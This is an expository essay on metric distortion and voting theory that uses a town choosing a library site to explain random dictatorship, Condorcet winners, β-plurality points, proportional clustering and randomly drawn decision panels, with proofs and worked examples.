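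The constants assume that the town can return to a plot it rejected earlier. Ghasemi and colleagues show that if it can't, a deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio of 2 + √5 for any number of options, but none can guarantee less than √13, or about 3.61. With three options, √13 is the best possible guarantee. The extra loss occurs because a rule may have to drop one of two equally popular options before it sees the third. With normalised values, the worst-case ratio is much higher, at least 850 for every deterministic rule with ten options and 128 voters.

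Random dictatorship keeps the same guarantee under this restriction. The town can draw one voter at the start and follow that voter's favourite as the ballot grows. The favourite only changes to the newest option, so the town never needs to return to an earlier one. Like the ex ante average for a panel, this bound doesn't cover cases where a landowner knows the result of the draw before deciding which plot to offer.

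### The option that nobody listed

In a hypothetical village, all n households live at practically the same spot. The ballot lists ten plots for sale, each one kilometre away along a different road. Every plot has a social cost, or total distance to the households, of n kilometres. The ratio of the winner's social cost to that of the best plot on the ballot is therefore 1 under any voting rule, which is the best possible ratio.

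There is also a meadow in the middle of the village that nobody has thought to propose. Its social cost is 0, so no finite multiple of it is as large as the winner's cost. If the meadow were ten metres from the households, the winner's cost would be 100 times the meadow's. A planner who knew every distance exactly would do no better than the vote, because the ballot contains no better option.

The distances between the voters would have shown that a much better site was geometrically possible. They are all zero, so the lower bound on the social cost of any conceivable option is also zero, far below the cost of the best plot on the ballot. The bound doesn't show that the meadow exists or that its owner would sell. Rankings of the ten plots can't show that a better site is possible, because the same rankings could come from households scattered so widely that no site would have a lower social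 cost than the best plot on the ballot.

The winner's ratio to the best conceivable option is its ratio to the best option on the ballot multiplied by that option's ratio to the best conceivable one. When the street votes on West and East, these are 30/20 = 1.5 and 20/12 ≈ 1.67, and their product is 2.5. A voting rule can limit the first ratio, but the second depends entirely on which options people put on the ballot.

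If the owner of the meadow decides to sell, the meadow will win a new vote, and the rule's bound holds as before. The bound does not cover a library that the village has already built a kilometre away. The library's ratio rises from 1 to 100, or without limit if the meadow is at position 0. Adding an option never raises the cost of the best option on the ballot, so an earlier winner's ratio can never fall.

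Strong preferences among the listed options don't fix this. Anshelevich and Postl call voters α-decisive if each voter's favourite is at most α times as far away as their second choice. For such voters, the distortion of random dictatorship falls to at most 2 + α − 2/n. Suppose the village had one plot one kilometre away and nine plots ten kilometres away. Every voter would be very decisive, with an α of 0.1, but the meadow would still be out of reach. Only an α of 0 brings back the bound of 2 − 2/n, because there is then an option at every voter's ideal point.

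If the town draws a household at random and adds its ideal point to the ballot, it can get a finite guarantee over every option anyone could propose, even if every other plot on the ballot is terrible. The expected social cost of the household's ideal point is at most 2 − 2/n times that of any such option, and the best option on the ballot is at least as good. If the town then uses a rule with distortion 3, the winner's expected social cost is less than six times that of any option anyone could propose. This guarantee is weak, and letting the drawn household decide alone would give a better one.

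### Drawing the options from the voters

Candidates for office are often members of the electorate, which suggests modelling the options as a random draw from the voters. *Of the People* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) analyses a majority vote between two candidates drawn independently in this way. If everybody is on a line, the expected ratio is at most 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. For arbitrary metric spaces, the paper proves an upper bound of 2 − 1/652 and gives an example in which the ratio approaches 1.5.

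The worst case on the line has just under half the voters at −1, about 29 per cent just to the right of 0, and about 21 per cent at 1. Because the voters near 0 are slightly closer to 1 than to −1, a candidate from 1 beats a candidate from −1, although the winner's social cost is about 1.83 times the loser's. This pairing comes up in about 21 per cent of elections, and in all the others the better candidate wins. If an adversary chose the two candidates, the ratio could be 3, but when they are drawn from the voters, a bad pairing is either rare or has a smaller ratio.

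The bound depends on the candidates coming from the same population as the voters. If two candidates are drawn independently from a different population, the bound is 2, even on the line.

The benchmark in all these results is the better of the two candidates drawn, so the guarantees don't cover options missing from the ballot. In the crossroads example, a vote between two front doors always has a ratio of 1, although with many households, choosing the crossroads itself would almost halve the total walk.

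A companion paper, *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017), draws any number m of candidates at random from the voters, and its upper bounds hold against the best point in the whole space. The simplest bound applies to every voting rule. Let o be that best point, SC(o) its social cost, and n the number of voters. By the triangle inequality, the winner's social cost is at most SC(o) plus n times the winner's distance from o. That distance is at most the sum of all the candidates' distances from o, and each candidate is on average SC(o)/n away. The winner's expected social cost is therefore at most (m + 1) × SC(o). With two candidates, even a rule that always elected the worse one would have an expected social cost at most three times that of the best point in the space.

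The choice of rule matters again on larger ballots. The paper proves that when candidates are drawn from the voters, the expected ratio stays below a constant for the Borda rule, and for rules in which each voter approves a fixed proportion of the candidates, no matter how many candidates there are. Under plurality, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of candidates. If an opponent chooses the candidates instead, the distortion of all these rules grows without limit.

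The town could apply this by drawing several households and putting each one's ideal site to a vote. The guarantee then covers plots nobody has offered, but only if the town can build at the sites the drawn households name.

### Voting without a printed list

Sometimes there are too many feasible options to list on a ballot, as when a city divides up its budget. For such cases, *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) proposes a rule that needs three short answers. It draws three voters at random, possibly the same person more than once. Two of them each name their favourite feasible option, and the third picks the winner from those two.

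The idea is that the result will be good if any two of the three are close to the best feasible option x. If both proposers are close to x, then both of their favourites are too, and the referee can't do much harm. If the referee and one proposer are close to x, then the referee has a good option to choose and will only pass it over for one that is at least as near. Write Z for each person's distance from x, with u and v for the proposers and w for the referee. The winner's distance from x is then at most twice the smaller of two numbers:

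max(Z(u), Z(v)) and Z(w) + min(Z(u), Z(v))

Random Referee has a distortion of at most 4.583, which is higher than the bound for random dictatorship, but it has a lower risk of a very bad outcome. Fain and colleagues measure this risk with squared distortion, the worst-case expected value of the squared ratio, which gives unlucky draws much more weight. Random Referee's squared distortion is at most 21, and 4.583 is the square root of 21. Fain and colleagues also proved that the squared distortion of any rule that uses only voters' top few options grows at least in proportion to the number of feasible options. Such a rule can't distinguish an option that a voter finds almost as good as their favourites from one that the voter finds dreadful.

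In an example from Anshelevich and Postl, a hundred voters choose between two options, X and W. Ninety-nine voters are at X, and one is halfway between the two and slightly prefers W. The social cost of W is 199 times that of X.

| | Random dictatorship | Random Referee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that W wins | 1 in 100 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Expected ratio | 2.98 | 1.06 |
| Expected squared ratio | 397 | 12.8 |

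Random dictatorship elects W whenever it draws the dissenter, but Random Referee elects W only if the dissenter fills at least two of the three roles.

Copeland's rule has a squared distortion of at most 25, and a deterministic rule with distortion 3, such as Plurality Veto, has a squared distortion of 9. These rules need every voter's ranking, while Random Referee needs input from only three voters.

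Random Referee's guarantee compares the winner with the best feasible option, whether or not anybody names it. This makes it broader than a guarantee for a printed ballot, which may omit a good option. But the proof assumes that the proposers can find their favourite among everything feasible. They will name the meadow if the villagers know they could build there, but if nobody has thought of it, they will name a plot a kilometre away, and the winner will be as bad as before.

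People who talk to each other may come up with options that none of them had in mind. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university that asks its members how to improve the campus. The individual answers might be a new gym, a new library and a new student centre. A vote on these three could not select what might be the best plan, which is to replace the gym equipment, remodel the dining halls and spend the rest on scholarships.

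Their procedure starts from one person's ideal point. In each round it draws two people at random, who can try to agree on any option. If they agree, that option becomes the proposal for the next round. Otherwise, the current proposal stands. The model assumes that they reach the Nash bargaining solution, the option that maximises the product of their gains over the current proposal.

The strongest results are for median graphs, which are networks where any three points have exactly one point that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Trees and grids are examples, and so are sets of yes-or-no issues such as the three neighbours' fountain, bench and clock. In these networks, the two people who meet settle on the median of their ideal points and the current proposal. If the clock is the current proposal and the neighbour who wants the fountain meets the one who wants the bench,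 they agree on none of the three items, which is the best outcome for the group.

As the rounds continue, the expected ratio to the best point in the network approaches a limit of at most 1.208. Nine rounds, which involve at most about twenty people, bring it below 1.22 for a population of any size. A rule that always adopts some person's ideal point can't guarantee a ratio below 2 on these networks. For the three neighbours, the procedure in the long run ends with none of the items 40 per cent of the time and with one person's favourite otherwise, which gives an expected ratio of 1.2. Choosing one neighbour at random to decide alone gives 4/3.

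In an arbitrary metric space, Fain and colleagues prove only that deliberation has a distortion of at most 3. This bound is weaker than the 2 − 2/n for random dictatorship, which adopts the ideal point of a randomly drawn person and is also possible in their model. Deliberation does protect better against bad luck, because its squared distortion is bounded by a constant and that of random dictatorship is not. The deliberation bounds assume that two strangers can find the best compromise between them, even if neither had thought of it before.

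## Can a choice made today withstand any rival proposed later?

If the town builds the library at the right household's front door, no later site can cut the total walk by more than half. Residents could still vote to move it, because a majority can gain from a move that lengthens the total walk, as the three western households would if they outvoted the two eastern ones. A town that wants its decision to last therefore needs to know whether a later proposal could win a majority against it.

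### Condorcet winners

A Condorcet winner is an option that no rival can beat in a majority vote. In a metric space, this means at least half the voters are at least as close to it as to any given rival. The rivals are usually the other options on a ballot, but in a metric space every point can be a rival.

On the street, the front door at 4 is a Condorcet winner against every point. Any site east of it is farther from the households at 3, 4 and 4, and any site west of it is farther from every household except the one at 3. This is an instance of the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black proved in 1948. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls it the most famous result about spatial models. The crossroads is a Condorcet winner too, because a site on one household's road is closer only to that household. Filtser and Filtser (2020), in *Plurality in Spatial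 Voting Games with Constant β*, note that every road network without loops has a Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet winner also limits the total walk. Its share p of the vote is at least one half against every rival, so by the formula for majorities, 2/p − 1, its distortion is at most 3. Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, states this bound for the options on a ballot, and it extends to the whole space if no point in the space beats the winner. The street that brought the ratio close to 3 had half the voters midway between the two plots. That example no longer applies if anyone can propose any point, because every voter would prefer the midpoint to the worse plot.

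### Three households and no stable site

Three households live at the corners of the triangular field, whose sides are again 2 long. Every possible site loses to some rival. No site can lie on all three sides of the triangle, and the nearest point on a side it misses is closer to both households at that side's ends, who outvote the third. Even the centre, which has the lowest total walking distance, loses to the midpoint of any side, because it is 1.155 from every household and the midpoint is only 1 from two of them.

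In a plane, there is normally no Condorcet winner. According to *On β-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games* (Aronov, de Berg and colleagues, 2020), one exists only if all the median lines, which have fewer than half the voters strictly on either side, meet in a single point. Even then, the slightest shift of one voter is generally enough to eliminate the winner.

A sequence of such votes can end almost anywhere. In the table, each new site is the mirror image of the previous one across the line through two households, moved slightly back toward the line so that both households gain. These gains are too small to appear in the table's rounded figures.

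| Vote | Who supports the new site | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the centre | | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| First | B and C | 2.31 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Second | C and A | 2.31 | 3.06 | 1.15 |
| Third | A and B | 2.31 | 3.06 | 4.16 |

After three majority votes, every household is at least twice as far from the library as it was at the start, and the total walk is 2.75 times as long. Repeating the three votes moves the site about 3 more units in the same direction.

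*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proves that if voters judge options by straight-line distance in two or more dimensions and no Condorcet winner exists, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to continuous preferences of almost any form, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Whoever sets the agenda can then reach virtually any point, including points that every voter likes less than some other option.

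So for a town that decides today, almost any site would lose to some site that nobody has proposed yet. Being beatable is little evidence that a site is bad, since even the centre of the triangle is beatable. The theorem assumes that voters always choose the nearer of two sites without thinking ahead, and that someone picks each proposal to reach a particular final site. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area of the space. In the example, A and B approved the third site for a gain too small to measure. A rule that ignores such gains, or requires more votes, would have stopped the sequence.

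### Demanding more votes

One remedy is to move the library only if a larger share of voters wants it to, but without further assumptions that share has to be very large. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe a result that Joseph Greenberg published in 1979. With d dimensions, some site can always withstand every challenger if a challenger needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes, and no lower threshold works for every set of voters. The threshold is two thirds in a plane and ten elevenths in ten dimensions. The worst case generalises the triangle to d + 1 voters who do not all lie in a space of fewer dimensions. Wherever the library is, some challenger can win over all but one of them.

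Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a threshold of 64 per cent is enough in any number of dimensions if voters' attitudes are similar enough. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later relaxed the conditions. In the version that Crès and Ünver summarise, these are:

- Voters judge options by straight-line distance from their ideal points.
- There are many voters, and their ideal points fill a bounded region without holes or dents (a compact, convex set).
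- The density of ideal points is σ-concave. For a positive number σ, this means that the density raised to the power σ is a concave function, so it can't have two separate peaks.

The safe choice is then the mean voter's ideal point, the average of all the positions.

To see where the figure comes from, suppose the voters are spread evenly over a triangular district and the library is at their average position. A rival site wins only the voters on its side of the line halfway between the two sites. Moving that line toward the library until it passes through it can only add voters to the rival's side. Of all lines through the average position, the one that gives the rival the most voters runs parallel to an edge of the district, with 5/9 of the voters, or 55.6 per cent, on the side of that edge. For the equivalent shape in d dimensions, the share is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d, which rises with d but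 never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent.

The average position depends only on the voters, so the town can calculate it before any site is for sale. But three equal villages at the corners of a triangle break the third condition, and two thirds of the voters would move the library away from the centre. The conditions rule out the divided electorates in which a stable choice would be most useful. A higher threshold also protects bad decisions. Miller points out that a rule under which many options are unbeatable responds poorly when voters' preferences change. If moving the library takes 64 per cent of the vote, it may stay at a site whose total distance from voters is up to 4.6 times that of the best site, because the formula 2/p − 1 now applies with p at 36 per cent.

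### Demanding a larger gain

Aronov and colleagues keep the simple majority but count a voter as preferring a rival only if it is closer by a certain factor. For a number β between 0 and 1, a point p is a β-plurality point if, for every rival q, at least half the voters satisfy

β × d(i, p) ≤ d(i, q)

With β = 1, this is a Condorcet winner. With β = 1/2, a rival wins a voter only if it is less than half as far from that voter as the chosen alternative. Aronov and colleagues relate the idea to election models in which charisma, party support or campaign spending makes a candidate seem closer to every voter than the candidate's policies are.

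Because β is a ratio, households with short walks need smaller savings to count as objectors. A household 100 metres from the library counts as an objector if the rival is 40 metres away, but a household 900 metres away doesn't if the rival is 500 metres away, although it would save 400 metres rather than 60.

In the triangle, the centre is a β-plurality point for β = √3/2, or about 0.866. The centre is 1.155 from each household, so a rival wins a household only if it is closer than 0.866 × 1.155 = 1. The circles of radius 1 around the three households touch at the midpoints of the sides but don't overlap, so no rival can win two households. No other site does better, because its distances to the two farther households add up to more than 2.31. At this β, the circles around those two households then overlap, and a rival in the overlap wins both.

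Aronov and colleagues proved that every set of voters in a plane has a point with β = √3/2. They find three lines that meet in one point p at angles of 60 degrees, each with at most half the voters strictly on either side. The lines cut the plane into six sectors, and any rival q lies in one of them. The three sectors opposite q form a half-plane that holds at least half the voters. From p, the direction to each of these voters differs from the direction to q by at least 60 degrees. By trigonometry, q is at least √3/2 times as far from each of them as p is.

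### The smallest ball that holds half the voters

Filtser and Filtser proved that every metric space has a β-plurality point with β = √2 − 1 (about 0.414). No rival is more than 1 + √2 (about 2.414) times closer than this point for a majority of voters. The proof uses only the triangle inequality.

For every point x, let R(x) be the radius of the smallest ball around x that holds at least half the voters. Let p be the point where R(p) is smallest, and scale distances so that R(p) = 1. (If R(p) is 0, at least half the voters are at p and no rival can win them.) Let q be any rival, at distance D from p.

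*The rival is near: D ≤ √2.* Fewer than half the voters are closer to q than R(q), by the definition of R(q). At least half are therefore at distance R(q) or more from q, and R(q) is at least 1 because no ball is smaller than the one around p. For each of these voters,

d(i, p) ≤ d(i, q) + D ≤ d(i, q) + √2 × d(i, q) = (1 + √2) × d(i, q)

*The rival is far away: D ≥ √2.* At least half the voters are within 1 of p. For each of them,

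d(i, q) ≥ D − d(i, p) ≥ √2 − 1 ≥ (√2 − 1) × d(i, p)

Since 1/(1 + √2) equals √2 − 1, at least half the voters satisfy the definition in both cases. A near rival can be up to 1 + D times closer, and a far one up to 1/(D − 1) times closer. These bounds are equal when D² = 2, so the two cases meet at D = √2.

The near case relies on R(q) being at least R(p), so p must have the smallest ball among all the points that could become rivals. If the town picks p from a map and a later rival is at a point not on the map, the proof doesn't cover that rival.

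### How close to a Condorcet winner can every group get?

No general guarantee can exceed β = 1/2. Suppose three households live 1 kilometre apart on a ring road 3 kilometres long. If the library is a kilometres from the nearest household, where a is at most 1/2, it is 1 − a from the second and 1 + a from the third. A rival between the second and third can be (1 − a)/2 from one and (1 + a)/2 from the other, which halves the walk for two of the three households. Filtser and Filtser show that the same limit applies to every road network with a loop.

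Until recently, the best possible β was known only to lie between 0.414 and 0.5. In August, Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that if voters' ideal points are available, one of them always achieves β = 1/2.

The proof starts from a lottery over all the options. Let m be the smallest number of voters that forms a majority, and let r(i) be the distance from voter i within which the lottery puts at least m/n of its probability. A theorem that Herbert Scarf proved in 1967, about cooperative games in which no coalition can do better by acting alone, implies that some lottery has the following property: no option is closer than r(i) to every voter i in a majority. Let h be the voter with the smallest r. The balls of radius r(i) around i and r(h) around h each hold more than half the probability, so they have some option c in common,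 and

d(i, h) ≤ d(i, c) + d(c, h) ≤ r(i) + r(h) ≤ 2 × r(i)

If a rival is less than half as far from voter i as h is, it is closer to i than r(i). No option is that close to a majority of voters, so no rival can be less than half as far as h from a majority of them.

The set of rivals can be infinite, so it can include every list of distances that describes a possible option. If the library is built at a certain household's front door, then no site that anyone could ever propose would more than halve the walk for a majority. The proof shows only that such a household exists. In the crossroads example, moving the library from one of the front doors to the hub exactly halves the walk for the other two households, so front doors can't guarantee a stronger limit.

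OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced this proof. It failed on the general problem of choosing several sites but solved the case of a single site. It then found the general proof when Cookson and colleagues gave it that solution as a starting point.

| Where voters and options can be | β that every set of voters can reach | β that some voters can't exceed |
|---|---|---|
| On a line or a road network without loops | 1 | 1 |
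| In a plane, straight-line distances | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| In three dimensions, straight-line distances | 0.577 | 0.866 |
| In four or more dimensions, straight-line distances | 0.557 | 0.866 |
| In any metric space, ideal points available | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In any metric space, ideal points may be unavailable | 0.414 | 0.465 |

For three dimensions, Aronov and colleagues take the median of the voters' positions along each axis, which guarantees a β of 1/√d in d dimensions. For higher dimensions, Filtser and Filtser obtained 0.557 by starting at the centre of the smallest ball. With straight-line distances, this centre always has a β of at least 1/2. If a rival keeps it from reaching 0.557, they show that a point part of the way towards that rival reaches 0.557.

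#### When nobody can build at a front door

The last row of the table is still open. An example with three voters and three sites rules out any β above 1/2:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Moving from Site 1 to Site 2 halves the distance for voters 1 and 2, moving on to Site 3 halves it for voters 2 and 3, and moving back to Site 1 halves it for voters 3 and 1. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) searched by computer for cycles in which each move reduces the distance by a larger factor. With at most four sites, there is always one from which no move more than halves the distance for a majority. With five sites, the reduction factor can be as high as 2.0775, and with six, 2.1019. Their worst example reaches 2.1508, so the true worst-case factor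 is between that and 2.414.

They also give another proof of the upper figure, which shows that the town would never cycle between sites if it moved the library only when a majority would be more than 1 + √2 times closer. Suppose each move in a series brings a majority closer by more than a factor α. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so for each move there is a voter who supports both it and the next one. Let z be that voter's distance to the site reached between the two moves. The triangle inequality implies that each z is less than (α + 1)/(α(α − 1)) times the one before. For α of 1 + √2 or more, that multiplier is at most 1, so z shrinks with every move, whereas in a cycle it would have to return to its starting value.

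These figures cover only rivals from the list the town chose from. If a better site can turn up outside that list, no positive β is safe. The village that put its library a kilometre away has no protection against the meadow, which would bring every household closer by an arbitrarily large factor.

### What a majority guarantee implies for the total walk

Kellerhals and Peters (2025), in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*, proved that a β-plurality point p has a social cost of at most 2/β + 1 times that of any point q in the space. Call the voters who satisfy β × d(i, p) ≤ d(i, q) loyal, and the others disloyal. A disloyal voter can reach p by way of q, so

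d(i, p) ≤ d(i, q) + d(q, p)

There are at least as many loyal voters as disloyal ones, so each disloyal voter's extra d(q, p) can be charged to a different loyal voter. For a loyal voter j, d(q, p) is at most d(j, p) + d(j, q). Adding this to the voter's own cost d(j, p) gives

2 × d(j, p) + d(j, q) ≤ (2/β + 1) × d(j, q)

Disloyal voters keep only their d(i, q). Summing over everyone gives SC(p) ≤ (2/β + 1) × SC(q).

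A Condorcet winner again gets a bound of 3. The bound is 3.31 for β = √3/2, 5 for β = 1/2 and 5.83 for β = √2 − 1. A town that cares only about the total walk should instead use the front door with the shortest total walk, which is always within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

The converse fails, since a decision with low distortion can still be overturned. Suppose 49 voters live at one end of a street and 51 at the other, and the library is at the end with 49. The total walk is 51/49, or about 1.04, times the minimum. But moving the library to the other end would leave 51 voters with no walk, so the present site isn't a β-plurality point for any positive β.

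### Stability from rankings alone

Finding any of the β-plurality points described so far requires knowing distances. Plurality Veto uses only voters' rankings. It gives each option a point for every first place, and voters then take turns removing points. Kellerhals and Peters showed that it always elects a point with β = √5 − 2, or about 0.236. This means that no majority of voters can be more than 2 + √5, or about 4.24, times closer to a rival on the ballot than to the winner.

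Suppose a majority S would each gain by a larger factor from moving from the winner p to a rival q. None of them ranked p first, so their first places gave more than half of all the points to options other than p. The members of S also cast more than half the vetoes, and there are not enough points elsewhere to absorb them. Some voter i in S must therefore have vetoed an option r that another member j of S ranked first. Since p still had points at that moment, i likes p at least as much as r, and

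d(i, p) ≤ d(i, r) ≤ d(i, q) + d(q, j) + d(j, r) ≤ d(i, q) + 2 × d(j, q)

Going from j to p by way of q and i gives

d(j, p) ≤ d(j, q) + d(q, i) + d(i, p) ≤ 3 × d(j, q) + 2 × d(i, q)

If x = d(j, q)/d(i, q), voter i gains by a factor of at most 1 + 2x and voter j by at most 3 + 2/x. The first bound rises with x and the second falls, and they meet at 2 + √5. At least one of the two voters therefore gains by a factor of at most 2 + √5, which contradicts the assumption.

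The step that replaces d(j, r) with d(j, q) is valid only if voter j ranked r above q, so q must have been on the ballot. A rival that is proposed after the vote can be closer to the voters by any factor, as the meadow is.

The town can avoid this limitation by putting every voter's ideal point on the ballot. Voter j's first choice r is then j's own position, so d(j, r) is zero whatever q is. The two factors become 1 + x and 2 + 2/x, which both equal 3 at x = 2. Plurality Veto then elects a voter's position with β = 1/3, and the guarantee covers every rival proposed later. The voters only have to rank one another's positions, as when a committee elects one of its own members.

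### One library or several

The same problem arose separately in research on clustering, which selects k centres to represent n data points, such as people. In 2019, Xingyu Chen, Brandon Fain and two colleagues asked how to place the centres so that no sufficiently large group has good reason to complain. A group may complain if some unused location is more than α times closer to every member than any chosen centre is. Their original version required a group of at least n/k people, while a stricter version uses the Droop quota, which requires only more than n/(k + 1).

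With one centre, the Droop quota is a simple majority. If p is not a β-plurality point, some rival is more than 1/β times closer for more than half the voters, and these voters form a group with a right to complain at α = 1/β. The two problems are therefore the same for k = 1, as Kellerhals and Peters pointed out. Chen and colleagues had proved that α = 1 + √2 is always achievable and that no α below 2 is, and Filtser and Filtser had found the same two limits for β-plurality.

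The August proof by Cookson and colleagues covers any number of centres, as long as they can be placed at voters' ideal points. For example, a town building three libraries can always place them at three voters' homes so that no other site would cut the walk by more than half for more than a quarter of the voters.

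## Can the people who will decide be chosen before the options exist?

A town that builds its library now has to keep the site even if better plots come up for sale later. If it instead appoints a panel in January to choose a site in June, the panel can consider a plot that goes on sale in May. The risk is that the panel's members prefer a site that suits them but few of their neighbours.

### Yes-or-no issues that nobody has foreseen

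Meir and colleagues give the example of academics who elect a committee to decide whether to run a new journal, where to hold the next workshop, and whether to hold it online because of a pandemic. Nobody could have listed the last issue when the committee took office. In their model, every person has a yes-or-no answer to each of m issues, including those that have not come up yet. Distance is again the Hamming distance, the number of issues on which two sets of answers differ. An outcome is also a set of m answers, so there are 2^m possible outcomes. A referendum on every issue would select the one with the lowest social cost.

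Suppose the committee is a random draw of k people who decide each issue by majority. The social cost is a sum over issues, and a ratio between two sums is never larger than the largest ratio between their corresponding terms. The worst-case ratio is therefore no larger with a thousand issues than with one, so the committee can be chosen without knowing how many issues will come up.

With one issue, let p be the share of a large population that is in the minority. The chance that at least two of three random members come from the minority is p² × (3 − 2p). If they do, the unhappy share of the population rises from p to 1 − p. The expected ratio to the best outcome is therefore

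1 + p × (3 − 2p) × (1 − 2p)

which is highest, at 1.316, when the minority is about 22.6 per cent. With only one member, the committee is a random dictator and the ratio can approach 2.

Meir and colleagues prove that the worst ratio for k members is 1 + Θ(1/√k), so its excess over 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, up to constant factors. A large random committee seldom errs when the majority is clear, so its worst case is an almost evenly split electorate, where an error does little harm. For 101 members, the worst split is about 54 to 46 and the ratio is about 1.04. If asking one member about one issue costs a fixed amount, the best committee size grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a town eight times as large needs four times as many members.

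Some members represent more people than others, so equal votes seem wasteful. Meir and colleagues also analyse committees in which every voter gives one unit of weight to the nearest member. With a single issue, voters in the majority all give their weight to members who agree with them, so the committee errs only if nobody from the majority is on it. For three members, the worst ratio falls from 1.316 with equal votes to 1.037.

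The advantage shrinks as the number of issues grows, because few voters find a member who agrees with them on everything. For issues that are statistically independent and alike, the bound on the error contains the factor exp(−k/(2m)^m), where k is the committee size and m the number of issues. The divisor (2m)^m is 2 for one issue, 216 for three and 100,000 for five, so the committee soon has to be enormous. If the number of issues is unlimited, weighted committees of every size have a worst-case ratio of at least 9/8. In the example that shows this, one group agrees on everything, and the other voters disagree with each other so much that each is closer to that group than to anyone else. Once a member of the group is on the committee, everybody follows that member, who then decides every issue alone. An unweighted committee of 1,000 has a better guarantee than 9/8.

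Other ways of using the distances between voters don't help either. Meir and colleagues prove that a random committee with equal votes has the best worst-case ratio among all rules that choose members and weights from those distances and decide one issue at a time. Their proof uses populations in which every pair of voters disagrees on the same number of issues, so the distances give no reason to prefer one member to another.

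### A panel whose names are public

In the yes-or-no model, every combination of answers is available. The building plots on a June ballot have no such structure and could be anywhere in the space. Suppose the town names k of its n residents in January, and an opponent who knows the names then decides which plots come up for sale. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the opponent can force a ratio of 5 − 12k/(n + 2k).

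Let every two residents live 2 apart, and let the opponent offer two plots at these distances:

| | From each panel member | From everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Good plot | 3 | 1 |
| Bad plot | 3 | 5 |

Both rows describe possible options, because in each row any two residents' costs differ by at most 2 and add up to at least 2. The panel is indifferent between the plots, so the opponent can make it prefer the bad one by moving that plot slightly closer to everyone. The good plot has a social cost of n + 2k and the bad one 5n − 2k. With 100 residents and a panel of 10, these are 120 and 480, a ratio of 4. If the panel is a tiny part of a city, the ratio is close to 5.

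Choosing the ten members more carefully would not have helped, because every group of ten is in the same position. In towns where some residents are more central than others, a careful choice does help, and it keeps the ratio below 5 everywhere. Write a for the plot that the panel picks, x for any other plot on the ballot, and H for the average social cost of the members' ideal points. Every resident i can reach a by way of any member j:

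d(i, a) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, a)

Adding this up over all residents and averaging over the members gives

SC(a) ≤ H + n × (members' average distance to a)

The panel picked a, so its members' average distance to a is no greater than their average distance to x. Member j can also reach x by way of each resident in turn, so n × d(j, x) is at most SC(v(j)) + SC(x), where v(j) is again j's ideal point. Together these give

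SC(a) ≤ 2H + SC(x)

If the town appoints the k residents whose ideal points have the lowest social costs, H is no higher than the average social cost of all residents' ideal points, which is at most 2 − 2/n times the social cost of any possible option. The ratio therefore never exceeds 5 − 4/n, whatever the opponent offers. A panel from the outskirts has no such limit, because H can be many times the lowest possible social cost.

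### Drawing the panel by lot

A lottery lowers the bound on the ratio from 5 to 3 if the plots do not depend on who wins a seat. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the expected ratio is at most 3 − 2k/n for any fair lottery, one that gives every resident the same chance, k/n, of a seat.

The proof follows the one for random dictatorship, with averages over the members in place of the drawn voter's distances. Let x be the best plot on the ballot, a the one that the panel picks, and M the members' average distance to x. Their average distance to a is no greater, so for every resident i who is not on the panel

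d(i, a) ≤ d(i, x) + 2M

There are n − k residents off the panel, and the members' own total is no higher for a than for x. Therefore

SC(a) ≤ SC(x) + 2 × (n − k) × M

If a fair lottery picks k members from n residents, the average of M is SC(x)/n, so the expected social cost of a is at most (3 − 2k/n) × SC(x). With 100 residents and 10 members, the bound is 2.8 times SC(x), compared with the factor of 4 that an opponent could force if the panel were known in advance. Setting k = 1 gives 3 − 2/n, the bound for random dictatorship.

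The proof uses only each resident's chance of a seat in the lottery, so the organisers can guarantee every neighbourhood a seat as long as everybody's chance stays the same.

A guarantee still holds if the panel misses the option that is best for its members as a whole. Brustle and colleagues point out that this can happen when members run out of time or misstate their preferences to influence the result. If the total distance from the members to the panel's choice is at most ρ times the minimum, the same steps give a bound of 2 + ρ − 2k/n. If the panel only ranks the plots and applies Plurality Veto, ρ is at most 3, so the bound is 5 − 2k/n.

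Equal chances are harder to achieve. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes the usual procedure for citizens' assemblies. Organisers invite a large random sample of residents, then draw the panel from those who volunteer, using demographic quotas. Without quotas, the panel would probably be older and more educated than the public. If nobody's chance of a seat is more than c times k/n, the proof above gives a bound of 1 + 2c × (1 − k/n). Suppose one invited resident in twenty accepts and the panel is a random draw from the volunteers. Each volunteer's chance is then twenty times the average, and the bound is about 41. The ratio comes near that figure only if the volunteers are close together and far from most other people, but the organisers can't rule this out in advance from a list of names and ages.

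### How many options there will be

A fair lottery can't guarantee less than 3 − 2k/n if the number of options is unlimited. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this with the options described earlier. All voters are 6 apart, and each of these options is 3 from every member of one group and 9 from everybody else. There is one such bad option for every possible panel, and one good option that is 3 from everybody. Whichever panel the lottery selects, its members are as close to their panel's bad option as to the good one. With 100 voters and a panel of 10, the good option has a social cost of 300 and each bad option has 30 + 810 = 840, which is 2.8 times as much.

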